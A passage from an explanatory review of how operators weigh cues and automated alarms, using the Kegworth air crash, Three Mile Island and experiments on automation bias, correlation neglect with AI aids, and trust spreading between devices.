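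The relief was therefore a spurious cue, produced by a third factor, the disconnection of the autothrottle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shuddering stops in 90% of cases when a pilot throttles back the faulty engine, and in 2% when the pilot throttles back the sound one. The likelihood ratio is 45, which would persuade almost anyone. But if disconnecting the autothrottle stops the shuddering in 80% of cases even when the pilot throttles back the sound engine, the ratio falls to 90/80, or about 1.1. The pilots would have had to know about this effect to see that the cue was almost worthless, and their training had not covered it.

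The smell also cleared after the shutdown, and the commander later said that this finally convinced him. The smell had probably come from damaged parts of the left engine rubbing against their seals. By then the left engine was running at lower power, which made further rubbing unlikely, so the smell would probably have cleared without the shutdown.

Some of the symptoms remained. *Boeing 737-400*, a summary by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, states that the airframe stopped vibrating. Trimble writes that the shuddering stopped but that the flight recorder still registered vibration, which many passengers could feel. The pilots apparently no longer noticed it.

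The left engine's vibration indicator reached the top of its scale within 2 seconds of the blade failure and stayed there for about 3 minutes, but neither pilot seems to have noticed. Older vibration indicators had a poor reputation, partly because they could respond to vibration from other sources. The newer system filtered out signals that did not match the speed of the engine's rotating parts. The commander seems to have known about the shortcomings of the older gauges, and his training on the 737 had not drawn his attention to the improvement. The gauge had become more valid, but the pilots probably still gave it little weight, which is the reverse of trusting a cue that has stopped being valid. The gauge's small electronic pointer was also hard to see next to digits of the same colour.

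Other valid evidence was available. In the 11 seconds before the crew throttled back the right engine, the aircraft rolled 16 degrees to the left, which was consistent with a loss of thrust on that side. Many passengers and three cabin attendants saw signs of fire from the left engine. Some passengers were puzzled when the commander announced that he had shut down the right engine, but none told the cabin crew. The three attendants later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

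The pilots' actions made the error harder to discover. Throttling back one engine would have been a reasonable test if they had then tried the other. But once the right engine was at low power, they could no longer compare the two engines' readings under the same conditions. They shut down the right engine about two minutes after the blade failure, although the checklist did not require this for vibration or smoke without abnormal engine readings. In simulator training, nearly every engine problem had ended in a shutdown.

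As the aircraft descended, the left engine needed little power and its vibration reading gradually fell to slightly above normal. The commander began to review what had happened, but a radio message interrupted him and he did not resume. The vibration returned to its maximum when he increased power to level off, and again neither pilot appears to have noticed. The left engine lost power about four minutes later, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway.

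### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 also involved a cue that seemed to confirm that an action had worked. Water stopped flowing to the steam generators, so the water that cooled the reactor heated up and expanded. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as intended. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor system.

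A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the accident found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators relied on the light and did not heed other indications, and the leak continued for more than two hours.

The light normally matched the valve's position because the valve normally responded to the signal. Suppose the valve closes in 98 of 100 cases. An operator who reads the light as "closed" is right 98% of the time. But the light looks the same in the other two cases, so its likelihood ratio for whether the valve has stuck is 1. Once the operator knows that the signal has been sent, the light is irrelevant to that question, and its apparent accuracy comes entirely from the reliability of the valve. The light still worked, but it had never measured the valve's position, which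 the operators used it to judge. A light connected to a position sensor on the valve could have shown the fault.

The temperature of the pipe below the valve was better evidence. Hot water and steam from the reactor heat this pipe when the valve is open, and one of the plant's procedures listed 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. However, a slight leak had kept the pipe near that temperature for some time before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings. They also expected the pipe to be hot because the valve had just opened. The recorded temperature reached 285 °F, well above what they were used to. The leak made the cue less reliable but not useless, because a much higher reading, or one that stayed high long after the valve should have closed, still indicated an open valve.

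The operators also misinterpreted the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. In normal operation, only the pressurizer contains steam and water fills the rest of the system, so the pressurizer's level indicates whether the whole system has enough water. The operators depended more on this cue because the reactor vessel had no level gauge.

The open valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As coolant escaped through it and pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled. Steam collected elsewhere in the system and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even though the reactor was losing water. The reading may have been correct for that tank, but it was no longer a valid measure of the water around the reactor core.

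The emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding water. But the President's Commission found that the operators were conditioned to keep the pressurizer at its specified level. They feared that the system would fill completely, leaving no cushion of steam to absorb changes in pressure, so they cut the flow from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was later uncovered and severely damaged.

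The valid evidence came from combining readings. Too much water in the system should have raised both the level and the pressure, but the pressure was falling. The operators could also have compared the pressure with the coolant temperature to tell whether the water was boiling. Each reading alone had a harmless explanation. The light made these explanations easier to accept, because an operator who believed the valve was closed had a reason to discount the hot pipe and no obvious reason to suspect a leak. A detection aid that marks the wrong place can affect how people interpret the other evidence in the same way.

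The operators' written instructions did not help much. According to the President's Commission, the procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping unless they closed a second valve, the block valve. The regulator had also concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system and paid too little attention to leaks of this size.

### Judging a cue after the outcome is known

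A cue is easy to call misleading after an accident, because investigators know by then which of the many readings mattered and can spend months studying a few seconds of recorded data. They also see a biased sample. If the end of the shuddering identifies the right engine in 99 out of 100 failures, those 99 crews land safely and attract little attention, and investigators write a long report about the other flight. Researchers would need data from all 100 flights to estimate the cue's validity.

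A fairer question is how far the people involved could have known to trust the cue at the time, and the answer differs between the two accidents. At Three Mile Island, anyone who checked how the light was connected could have found out that it did not measure the valve's position. The operators' reliance on the light was understandable, but the design had this weakness before anything went wrong.

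Some people already knew about the problem with the pressurizer level. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. The pressurizer level rose there too, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The plant was at low power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. Engineers at the manufacturer warned in internal memos that operators might repeat the mistake, but the warning did not reach the crew at Three Mile Island.

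The pilots at Kegworth had less reason to distrust the end of the shuddering. Nobody had taught them that disconnecting the autothrottle could stop it, and Trimble remarks that it would have taken an exceptional crew to question the connection. Calling this cue misleading therefore depends heavily on hindsight. This does not excuse the pilots' first decision, to throttle back the right engine before they had any clear evidence against it. Nor does it fully excuse disregarding the vibration gauge, because a Boeing bulletin from March 1988 had introduced a procedure for high engine vibration, which implied that the gauge was worth reading.

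The weight an operator can reasonably give a cue can also change during an emergency. At Three Mile Island, residual heat was a sensible explanation for the hot pipe in the first few minutes, but a much weaker one after an hour, when the pipe should have cooled. An operator who knew how long the pipe usually takes to cool could see this without knowing the outcome.

Experiments avoid much of the hindsight problem because the researchers decide in advance which cue will fail. Youmans and Ohlsson could count everyone who faced the failed display, including those who coped with it. Their success rates are therefore a better guide than accident reports to how often people cope with a failed cue, at least among students with little training. Accident reports are better evidence of how a cue can lose its validity in a real plant or aircraft, where several things change at once and nobody has announced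 that a second display contains the answer.

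## How do operators weigh an alarm against the raw evidence?

An alarm is one more cue, and the weight it deserves depends on how reliable it is and how much it adds to what the operator already knows. Operators show automation bias when they give an automated signal, or its absence, more weight than its reliability warrants. This bias is hard to identify because even an operator who weighs every alarm perfectly will follow some false ones. Operators can also give a reliable aid too little weight.

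### How much weight does an alarm deserve?

Suppose the owner of the cooling plant installs an aid that checks the pump every hour and reports either "fault" or "no fault". It detects 93% of faults and gives a false alarm in 7% of sound hours. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.93/0.07, or 13.3. The proper weight is the natural logarithm of this ratio:

weight of an alarm = log(0.93/0.07) ≈ 2.59

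A report of "no fault" has a weight of −2.59. As with any cue, the operator should add this weight to the weights of the other evidence.

This calculation assumes that the aid is equally accurate in faulty and sound hours. If the aid detects a share H of faults and gives false alarms in a share F of sound hours, the weights are log(H/F) for an alarm and log((1 − H)/(1 − F)) for its absence, and these can differ a lot in size. The calculation also assumes that the aid is equally reliable in all conditions and that its errors are independent of the operator's evidence, given the state of the pump.

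An alarm is equally strong evidence of a fault whether faults are common or rare, but the probability of a fault after an alarm also depends on how common faults are. If the pump is failing in one hour out of 11, an alarm raises the probability of failure to 57%. If it is failing in one hour out of 101, the same alarm raises it to only 12%.

If half of all hours are faulty, an operator with a d' of 2 working alone would detect 84% of faults and give false alarms in 16% of sound hours. With the aid, and weighting it perfectly, the same operator would detect 95% of faults and give false alarms in 5% of sound hours. Even then, the operator would follow the aid in 62% of the sound hours when it gives a false alarm. Following a wrong alarm is therefore not enough to prove automation bias. A researcher would have to show that people follow wrong alarms more often than perfect weighting implies.

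Some measures of misuse don't account for this. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 military personnel search sonar images with an imperfect aid that circled possible targets. They measured misuse as the share of wrong cues a person accepted and disuse as the share of correct cues a person rejected, and treated 0% on both as calibrated use. The ideal operator in the example would score 62% for misuse and 1% for disuse.

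### Seven ways to combine two judgments

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's use of an aid with seven statistical models. In three experiments, 108 people (after exclusions) judged whether images made of blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. Each person did 100 trials alone and 100 with an aid that had a d' of 3 and was right 93% of the time. The researchers told them how reliable the aid was, and they learned after every trial whether their own answer was correct. In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence.

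The table gives the predicted d' for an operator whose unaided d' is 2. The last column gives the average difference between each model's predictions and the participants' actual sensitivity, so a positive number means participants did worse than the model predicted.

| Strategy | Rule | Predicted d' | Prediction minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Average both strengths of evidence, with more weight for the more sensitive source | 3.61 | 1.00 |
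| Uniform weighting | Average both strengths of evidence equally | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shift the threshold by the ideal amount after each signal | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answer "no" only if both sources do | 3.09 | 0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follow the more sensitive source | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.90 | 0.11 |
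| Coin flip | In a disagreement, follow the aid half of the time | 2.42 | −0.27 |

People fell short of the best combination by one unit of d'. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the aid gave no number in one experiment, which made optimal weighting impossible. The best possible strategy there was the optimal contingent criterion, and people fell 0.65 short of it. In all three experiments, they were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They could have reached 93% by copying the aid without looking at the dots.

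Probability matching came closest to predicting participants' sensitivity, but they probably did not use it, because their answers would then have depended on the aid far more than they did. Participants shifted their thresholds in the right direction, to −0.54 after one signal and 0.60 after the other, but the ideal values were about −1.19 and 1.19. Shifts of this size would suit an aid that was right about 78% of the time. Participants therefore gave the aid roughly half the weight it deserved, which is the opposite of automation bias.

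Two explanations fitted the answers about equally well. People may have shifted their thresholds too little in response to the aid, or each person may have had a fixed probability of following the aid whenever they disagreed with it. The second explanation works only if these probabilities were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 across people, which Bartlett and McCarley find unlikely, so they tentatively favour the first. Testing people on images of varying difficulty could distinguish the two explanations, because people who shift their thresholds should overrule the aid mostly when their own evidence is strong.

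The participants also seem to have ignored the aid's ratings. At a rating of 0.2, the aid's answer had a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, so it deserved little weight. At a rating of 2, the ratio was about 400. Participants could have used this difference simply by following the aid when the rating was high and overruling it when the rating was low, yet they did no better with the rating than without it. The instructions said only that answers with higher ratings were more likely to be correct, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that people may have wanted to avoid the effort of remembering the rating.

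### Counting the same evidence twice

An alarm can also be a redundant cue. Suppose the aid uses only the pump's vibration reading and sounds an alarm whenever vibration is high. The operator has already seen the high reading, which raised the odds of failure to 1 to 1 in the earlier example. If the operator then commits an error called correlation neglect, treating the alarm as new evidence with the same likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become 10 to 1 and the estimated probability of failure rises to 91% when it should stay at 50%.

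Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, modelled when it makes people less accurate than they would be alone. In the basic version of the model, a person and an AI system each have a set of equally informative cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who neglects the overlap calculates

total evidence = ℓ_H + β·ℓ_A

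and chooses the answer that the total favours. Here ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the log likelihood ratios from the person's and the AI's cues, and β is the person's trust in the AI. A β of 1 gives the AI's evidence its full weight, as if it were all new.

Imagine an operator who uses ten such cues and is right 84% of the time. An aid with two cues is right 67% of the time on its own. If the operator lacks both cues, adding them raises accuracy to 86%. If the operator already has both, they count double, and accuracy falls to 83% because the other eight cues have too little influence.

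With a β of 1, the aid can do harm only if more than half of its cues overlap with the operator's. At an overlap of 90%, the operator in the example would do worse with an aid than without one if the aid was right less than 81% of the time. Below that level, a more capable aid can do more damage than a very weak one, because it gives the operator more evidence to count twice. Lower trust reduces the damage, so undertrust can partly compensate for correlation neglect. With a β of 0.5, the aid would need to be right only 78% of the time to be useful.

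The model's formula predicts small losses, never more than about 6% of unaided sensitivity for an operator with a β of 1. But the main version of the model assumes that both answers are equally common and that people choose the more likely one. Overconfidence would matter more in a plant where the operator shuts down the pump only when the probability of failure exceeds a set limit. If that limit were 80%, the operator who counted the vibration twice would shut down a pump that was as likely to be sound as failing.

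Kong and colleagues applied the model to an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from a language model (GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b), and answered again. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The results ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how well the workers allowed for overlap. The main problem appeared to be undertrust, with an estimated β of only 0.285. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

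This is weak evidence about how operators treat shared information, because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. The estimate of trust may also be too low, because the researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered a question correctly in up to 50 attempts, a figure the workers did not know. In a simulation, a rule that weighed the measured signals properly improved accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but reduced it by 1.4 points with Llama. The researchers think the workers did better than the rule with Llama because they could read Llama's answers and judge the reasoning.

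### Following a wrong pointer

People relied much more heavily on an aid in a visual search experiment. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, asked 56 students to find a target among 48 similar toy-block objects in a room. Before each search, the students studied a picture of the target for five seconds in an augmented-reality headset, which displays images over the wearer's view of the room. They then searched with an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its location, an icon that kept its picture in view, or no help.

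For half the students, the cues were always right. For the other 28, each cue was wrong on two of its 12 trials. On these trials, the room contained a lookalike instead of the target, and the arrow and map led to it. The correct response was to select a practice block to indicate that the target was absent.

Warden and colleagues report error rates on these trials of about 92% for the arrow and map and 60% for the icon. They also report accuracies of 13% for the arrow and 43% for the icon, which imply error rates of 87% and 57%. Either way, the students usually chose the lookalike when a location cue led them to it. But they took longer than on trials with a correct cue, so they were not following the arrow entirely blindly.

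To estimate how many of these errors were due to automation bias, Warden and colleagues used the error rate without a cue, about 30%, as a measure of ordinary misjudgment. They attributed half of the 60% error rate with the icon, and most of the 92% rate with the location cues, to automation bias.

Subtraction is a crude way to separate blind reliance on the cue from ordinary mistakes. If some students follow the cue without checking and the rest make ordinary mistakes 30% of the time, the share who follow it blindly must be 43% for the icon and 89% for the location cues. The 30% baseline is also doubtful, because it comes mostly from searches in which the target was present. Rejecting a close lookalike from memory is probably harder, so ordinary mistakes may explain more of the errors. Because the cues were right in 10 of 12 trials, a student with only a vague memory of the target also had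 good reason to follow them.

The icon is also not comparable to a wrong arrow, because it still showed the correct target and was false only in implying that the target was in the room. A student who chose the lookalike had failed to notice that it differed from an accurate picture. The experiment shows that a continuously visible picture helped people reject a lookalike, but it is less clear that the icon caused automation bias. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because there were only 28 students and two wrong trials per cue.

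Relying heavily on the arrow still improved accuracy on average. When the cues were correct, accuracy was 89% with the arrow and 80% with the icon, and responses were much faster with the arrow. Over correct and wrong cues combined, accuracy was about 76% with the arrow and 74% with the icon, compared with 65% without a cue. At these rates, the arrow gives higher accuracy than the icon as long as it is right more than 77% of the time. The icon could still be better where following a wrong arrow is especially dangerous, such as when a soldier is identifying a target.

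### When no alarm becomes a cue

Operators may also treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In breast cancer screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a patient for further tests. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas with prompts so that readers do not overlook them. Readers must still judge for themselves whether any area, with or without a prompt, could be cancer.

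Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, explain how a missing prompt can influence a decision. These tools detect most cancers but give many false prompts. Suppose a tool marks something in 90% of cases with cancer and 50% of cases without it. A prompt then multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, while the absence of a prompt multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, a fivefold reduction. A reader who learns from experience will rightly find the absence of a prompt more informative, even though the designers intended readers to use only the prompts.

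The reader may then search an unmarked image less thoroughly and miss a cancer that the tool has also missed. Or the reader may see a moderately suspicious area but, without a prompt, require stronger evidence before recalling the patient. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance" because it can be a rational response to experience. Screening programmes can handle only a limited number of recalls, so readers who recall more patients because of prompts have a reason to be stricter about other cases.

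A missing prompt may be less informative in difficult cases. Suppose its likelihood ratio for cancer is 0.2 on average, but the tool marks only 55% of faint cancers and 50% of similar-looking healthy areas. For faint areas, the ratio is then 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, so a missing prompt should hardly affect the decision. A reader who applies the average ratio to a faint area will give the missing prompt far too much weight. A cue that deserves its weight on average can therefore mislead people in the cases where they most need help.

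Even readers who don't trust the tool too much can do worse with it. Checking false prompts takes time away from the rest of the image, and a reader who sees a correct prompt among many obviously false ones may dismiss them all. In their earlier case study, Alberdi and colleagues found that the tool reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others. The harmful effects could occur even when readers said they distrusted the tool. Their account lists possible causes but does not show how common each one is.

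### Errors that people can see

Most participants in a small robot experiment noticed the misleading cues. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports the experiment together with a replication. Participants watched an industrial robot arm move towards one of six coloured squares and selected its destination on a tablet as quickly as they could. A screen on the robot showed eyes or arrows that indicated the destination one second before the arm moved, but these cues were wrong in two of 38 trials. Another group had no cues.

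At the end, 13 of the 14 people who saw eyes and 12 of the 14 who saw arrows reported the mismatch, as did 11 of 14 in each group of the replication. In total, 47 of 56 people (84%) reported it. The errors were much easier to discover than a lookalike in the search experiment, because people could see the arm move to a different square from the one the eyes or arrows had indicated, without having to compare what they saw with a remembered picture.

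Participants who noticed a wrong cue may still have followed it, since they could select the wrong square before seeing where the arm went. But the errors did affect how they used later cues. Participants responded more slowly for a while after the two wrong trials, then largely recovered as the cues continued to be right. This adjustment was reasonable, because just after the errors the cues had been right in 18 of 20 trials so far, and by the end they had been right in 36 of 38.

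People also notice that a cue is wrong only if they use it. In an earlier version of the experiment, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch did not tell participants that the cues predicted the robot's movements. Many participants said they had not actively used the cues, and many did not notice when the cues were wrong.

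## By which signs do operators judge that the automation is failing?

Operators judge an automated aid mainly by its mistakes, but they may see few of them and cannot always tell which answers were wrong. So they also rely on other signs, such as how often an alarm sounds, how silly an error looks, whether a neighbouring device has failed, or what the system is called. Most of these signs are relevant only under some conditions.

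### Four conditions for an accurate judgment

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues apply the lens model to this judgment in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. They distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness, meaning how well it meets a person's standards for a particular task, from the trustworthiness that the person perceives. How closely the two match depends on how relevant and available the cues are, and on how the person detects and uses them.

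Suppose the supplier of the cooling plant's pump aid keeps a log of every alarm and of what technicians found afterwards. The log is relevant because it indicates how accurate the aid is. It is available only if the supplier lets the operator see it. The operator must also detect it, and may not if the link is hidden in a menu. In this model, utilization means the operator interprets the log correctly and gives it the right weight.

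An irrelevant cue fails only the condition of relevance. The operator can see it, notices it and gives it weight it does not deserve, so the mistake occurs at the stage of utilization. However, Schlicker and colleagues define utilization only for relevant cues and mention irrelevant ones under relevance. One of their examples is human-like design, which tends to increase trust even though a designer can give any system a human voice, regardless of what the system can do. In another, someone relies on a colleague's opinion that is unrelated to the system's accuracy, though they add that such opinions can be relevant.

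A cue's relevance can also depend on who is assessing the system. Schlicker and colleagues imagine an AI system that classifies skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A single accuracy figure for all patients would then overstate how well the system works for someone with dark skin.

The model has a second level, at which one person's judgment becomes a cue for others. If an operator calls the pump aid useless after one false alarm, colleagues who have never used it may start to distrust it. Three colleagues who all heard about the same false alarm provide no more evidence than one, although their opinions may seem independent. The paper does not test this conceptual model in an experiment.

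### How often the alarm sounds

In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton tested whether people respond to an alarm's accuracy or only to how often it sounds. Sixty students operated a simulated mine, earning 3 minerals per second while they kept the mouse inside a moving box. A cart in a hidden window sometimes turned red, and students who switched to that window and pressed the space bar while it was red earned another 100 minerals. If they pressed it while the cart was blue, they lost 50. An automated tone signaled when the cart was ready, but it was sometimes wrong.

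Each of the four groups heard a different version of the tone. The versions had nearly the same sensitivity, with a d' of about 2.3, but different thresholds. The likelihood ratios in the table follow from the hit and false alarm rates.

| Hit rate | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a tone | Share of tones answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 15% | 6.1 | 99% |
| 85% | 10% | 8.5 | 94% |
| 75% | 5% | 15 | 95% |
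| 67% | 3% | 22 | 99% |

Students who heard more tones checked the cart more often after a tone. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they checked without a tone or in how fast they responded to one. Zuniga and colleagues concluded that the students ignored how the automation behaved and focused on the alarm rate.

This conclusion goes further than the data. If students in every group answer about 97% of tones, those who hear more tones will make more checks. The students did not adjust to the accuracy of the tone, but nothing indicates that they treated a high rate of tones as a sign of good or bad automation.

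Answering every tone was also the right strategy. If a check took two seconds, the student lost 6 minerals of drilling, so checking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a full cart was above 6%. The tone was right more than half the time in all four groups. Zuniga and colleagues suspect that the small loss from checking explains the result. They also point out that students received no message when a full cart set off no tone, so they had little opportunity to learn about misses.

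An operator who knows how common faults are can learn something from the alarm rate. If a pump is failing in about 10 of every 1,000 hours and the aid sounds one alarm in each of 80 of those hours, at least about 70 of the alarms must be false. An unusually low rate can also suggest a problem. If an alarm normally sounds five times a week, at random moments, the chance of a week without any alarm is only 0.7%, so a silent week is a reason to test the alarm. But a high rate alone does not show that an aid is bad at telling faults from normal operation, because its threshold may just be lenient.

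### Errors that look absurd

Airport security officers search X-ray images of baggage for weapons, sometimes with an aid that marks suspicious objects. A false alarm can mark something that resembles a weapon or something that obviously does not. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how this difference affects people's decisions. They had 120 psychology students look for guns and knives in 256 images, half of which contained a weapon. The aid was right in 91% of images for half of the students and in 72% for the others.

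For half of the students in each of these groups, the false alarms were plausible: the aid marked objects shaped like a weapon, such as part of a suitcase's roller that resembled a gun. For the rest, it marked objects such as a plastic box. Both kinds of false alarm are errors, so they affect the aid's reliability equally.

The results show that plausible cues led to worse performance and more compliance than implausible ones, although the abstract states the opposite. Students with plausible false alarms had a d' of 2.14, compared with 2.57 for those with implausible ones, and followed 79% of the aid's alarms instead of 70%. Their response threshold was also lower, at −0.21 compared with 0.18. The results section also describes this shift the wrong way round, but its formula makes the direction clear. These averages correspond to about 90% hits and 19% false alarms with plausible cues, and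 87% hits and 7% false alarms with implausible ones.

The difference in compliance looks small because the compliance rates include responses to correct alarms. Only about 19% of alarms were false, averaged over the two levels of reliability. If students treated correct alarms the same way in both groups, they must have followed plausible false alarms about 50 percentage points more often than implausible ones.

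But the students do not seem to have used absurd errors as a sign of a bad aid. Neither their trust in the aid nor their estimates of its reliability depended on how plausible its errors were. They judged reliability poorly in general, estimating it at about 71% for the aid that was right 91% of the time and 62% for the one that was right 72%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the students may have expected a machine to make different mistakes from a person.

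Chavaillaz and colleagues summarise earlier visual search experiments by Poornima Madhavan and colleagues that had a different result. When an aid missed several targets that were easy to see, participants trusted their own abilities more than the aid, even in complex cases where the aid was right. When the misses were hard to notice, the pattern was reversed. Missing easy targets did not change how well participants detected targets, but it made them more willing to report one. Aids that gave obviously false alarms had similar effects on trust and self-confidence.

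Whether an error on an easy image is relevant depends on what the operator wants to know. If the same images were difficult for the aid and for people, missing an obvious knife would suggest that the aid misses most hidden ones too. If the difficulty of an image for the aid is unrelated to its difficulty for people, such an error is still evidence about the aid's overall reliability, but no more than any other error.

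An aid's errors on easy cases can also do less harm than errors on hard ones, because a person is likely to correct them. For example, an aid might miss 10 of every 100 weapons, while a screener searching without it finds 95% of obvious weapons and 50% of hidden ones. If the screener accepts the aid's correct alarms, the two together miss 0.5 weapons in 100 when the aid misses only obvious ones, and 5 when it misses only hidden ones. The aid that misses obvious weapons is therefore more useful, provided that the screener keeps searching images that trigger no alarm and does not start to ignore correct alarms.

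### When another device fails

Operators usually have several automated devices, and a fault in one may affect how they treat the rest. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009) tested 36 people who monitored two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The participants seemed to form one impression of how reliable the whole system was, rather than judging each aid by its own record. Researchers call this system-wide trust, as opposed to component-specific trust, where a fault in one device affects trust only in that device.

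Using more gauges did not stop an unreliable aid from affecting operators' trust in the others. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better overall when given information and feedback about the aids, but how often they agreed with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a later experiment with eight gauges, a single unreliable aid still affected trust in the others, more so when it gave false alarms than when it missed faults.

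Rice and colleagues also surveyed people about imaginary failures. In one survey, 94 people imagined being on a flight, and some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake. They then rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat's video screen. In another, 120 people did the same for a rental car with a faulty low-fuel light. In both surveys, average trust was significantly lower after a failure, and the researchers concluded that distrust had spread to the other devices. However, the test they report averages trust over all devices, including the failed one, so on its own it does not show how far the distrust spread.

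Some spread of distrust from one device to another would be reasonable, because the devices on an aircraft share an owner and a maintenance crew, and some share a power supply. Suppose one aircraft in ten is poorly maintained, and each device fails on 5% of flights in those aircraft and 1% in the others. The autopilot then has a 1.4% chance of failing on a given flight. If the oxygen masks fail, the chance that the aircraft is poorly maintained rises from 10% to 36%, and the chance that the autopilot fails rises to 2.4%, which gives a passenger a reason to trust the autopilot slightly less.

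A long record of the autopilot working would make the mask failure almost irrelevant. If the autopilot has worked on each of the last 100 flights and maintenance has not changed, its chance of failing is 1.01% without the mask failure and 1.04% with it. The less an operator knows about a device, the more relevant a fault in another device can be.

In the gauge experiments, the researchers set each aid's reliability separately, so one aid's errors were no evidence of the other's accuracy. Participants could not be sure of this at first, though they could have learned it from the aids' records. The few studies that gave people more time are consistent with people learning this. In John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments from the early 1990s, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant over several days, with one subsystem that sometimes failed and two that always worked. Their trust in one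 subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews these experiments and reports that only three trust studies lasted several days, all of which found component-specific trust. It also describes a study in which people showed system-wide trust in four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, so looking different is apparently not enough to make people judge devices separately.

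Lopez and colleagues tried different voices instead. They had 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all the rooms, and the others had a separate voice and name for each room. All the rooms worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room worked only 60% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure. The table gives average trust on a scale from 0 to 100.

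| Room | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room. With one voice, trust in the other three rooms rose significantly, the opposite of what the gauge experiments would predict. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because ratings for the other rooms changed when one room failed.

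The rise in trust may have been justified. Students used each room's automation in about a third of trials, so their first rating was based on roughly four successes per room. By the second rating, they had seen many more. Lopez and colleagues object to this explanation because the rooms' reliability had not changed. But a long perfect record is better evidence than a short one, so trust should rise even when reliability stays the same. On this reading, it was instead the students with four voices who failed to learn from the record.

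The number of voices affected the ratings but not how well the lights worked. It had no significant effect on what the students did. Both groups used the faulty room's automation less and still hardly ever overrode it by hand. A voice can also give a false impression of how a system works. Four voices may run on the same software, in which case a fault in one would be evidence about the others.

### Names and manners

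A system's name can influence how people use it. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for military targets in simulated radar images. Each image appeared for one second, and an aid then gave a 25%, 50% or 75% confidence rating that it contained a target. Some students read that the aid was called "SUPER CONTRAST DETECTOR" and used sophisticated algorithms with superior test scores. The others read that it was called "CONTRAST DETECTOR", was obsolete and had scored poorly.

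The two aids gave equally good advice. At each confidence rating (25%, 50% or 75%), that percentage of images contained a target, so describing the aid as "expert" or "novice" gave students no further information. The description had no significant effect when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in 15.7 of 24 images, with a false alarm rate of 68%, and those with the "novice" aid in 12.8, with a rate of 58%. The difference in reports was similar at 75% confidence but only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and there was no significant difference at 25%.

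The students had good reason to believe the description at first, since superior test scores are normally valid evidence. But they learned after each of their 192 decisions whether they had been right, so they had some chance to discover that the rating was accurate. The description seems to have mattered most when students could see little for themselves. Similarly, an operator who cannot check the pump directly may rely more on the supplier's reputation than one who can hear it grinding.

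Automation can also vary in politeness, which researchers call automation etiquette. An aid may interrupt an operator or wait, and it may apologise for an error or simply report it. Lopez and colleagues had their assistants report failures neutrally, without an apology, because the way someone responds to a failure can change how much trust they lose. If a designer has attached the same apology to every error message, operators can't use it to judge the system's accuracy, but the failure report itself is valid evidence, whatever its tone.

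An aid that interrupts the operator during another task may be just as accurate as one that waits, but it takes attention away from that task. The operator may then have good reason to dislike the aid but no reason to doubt its diagnoses.

### When reliability falls without warning

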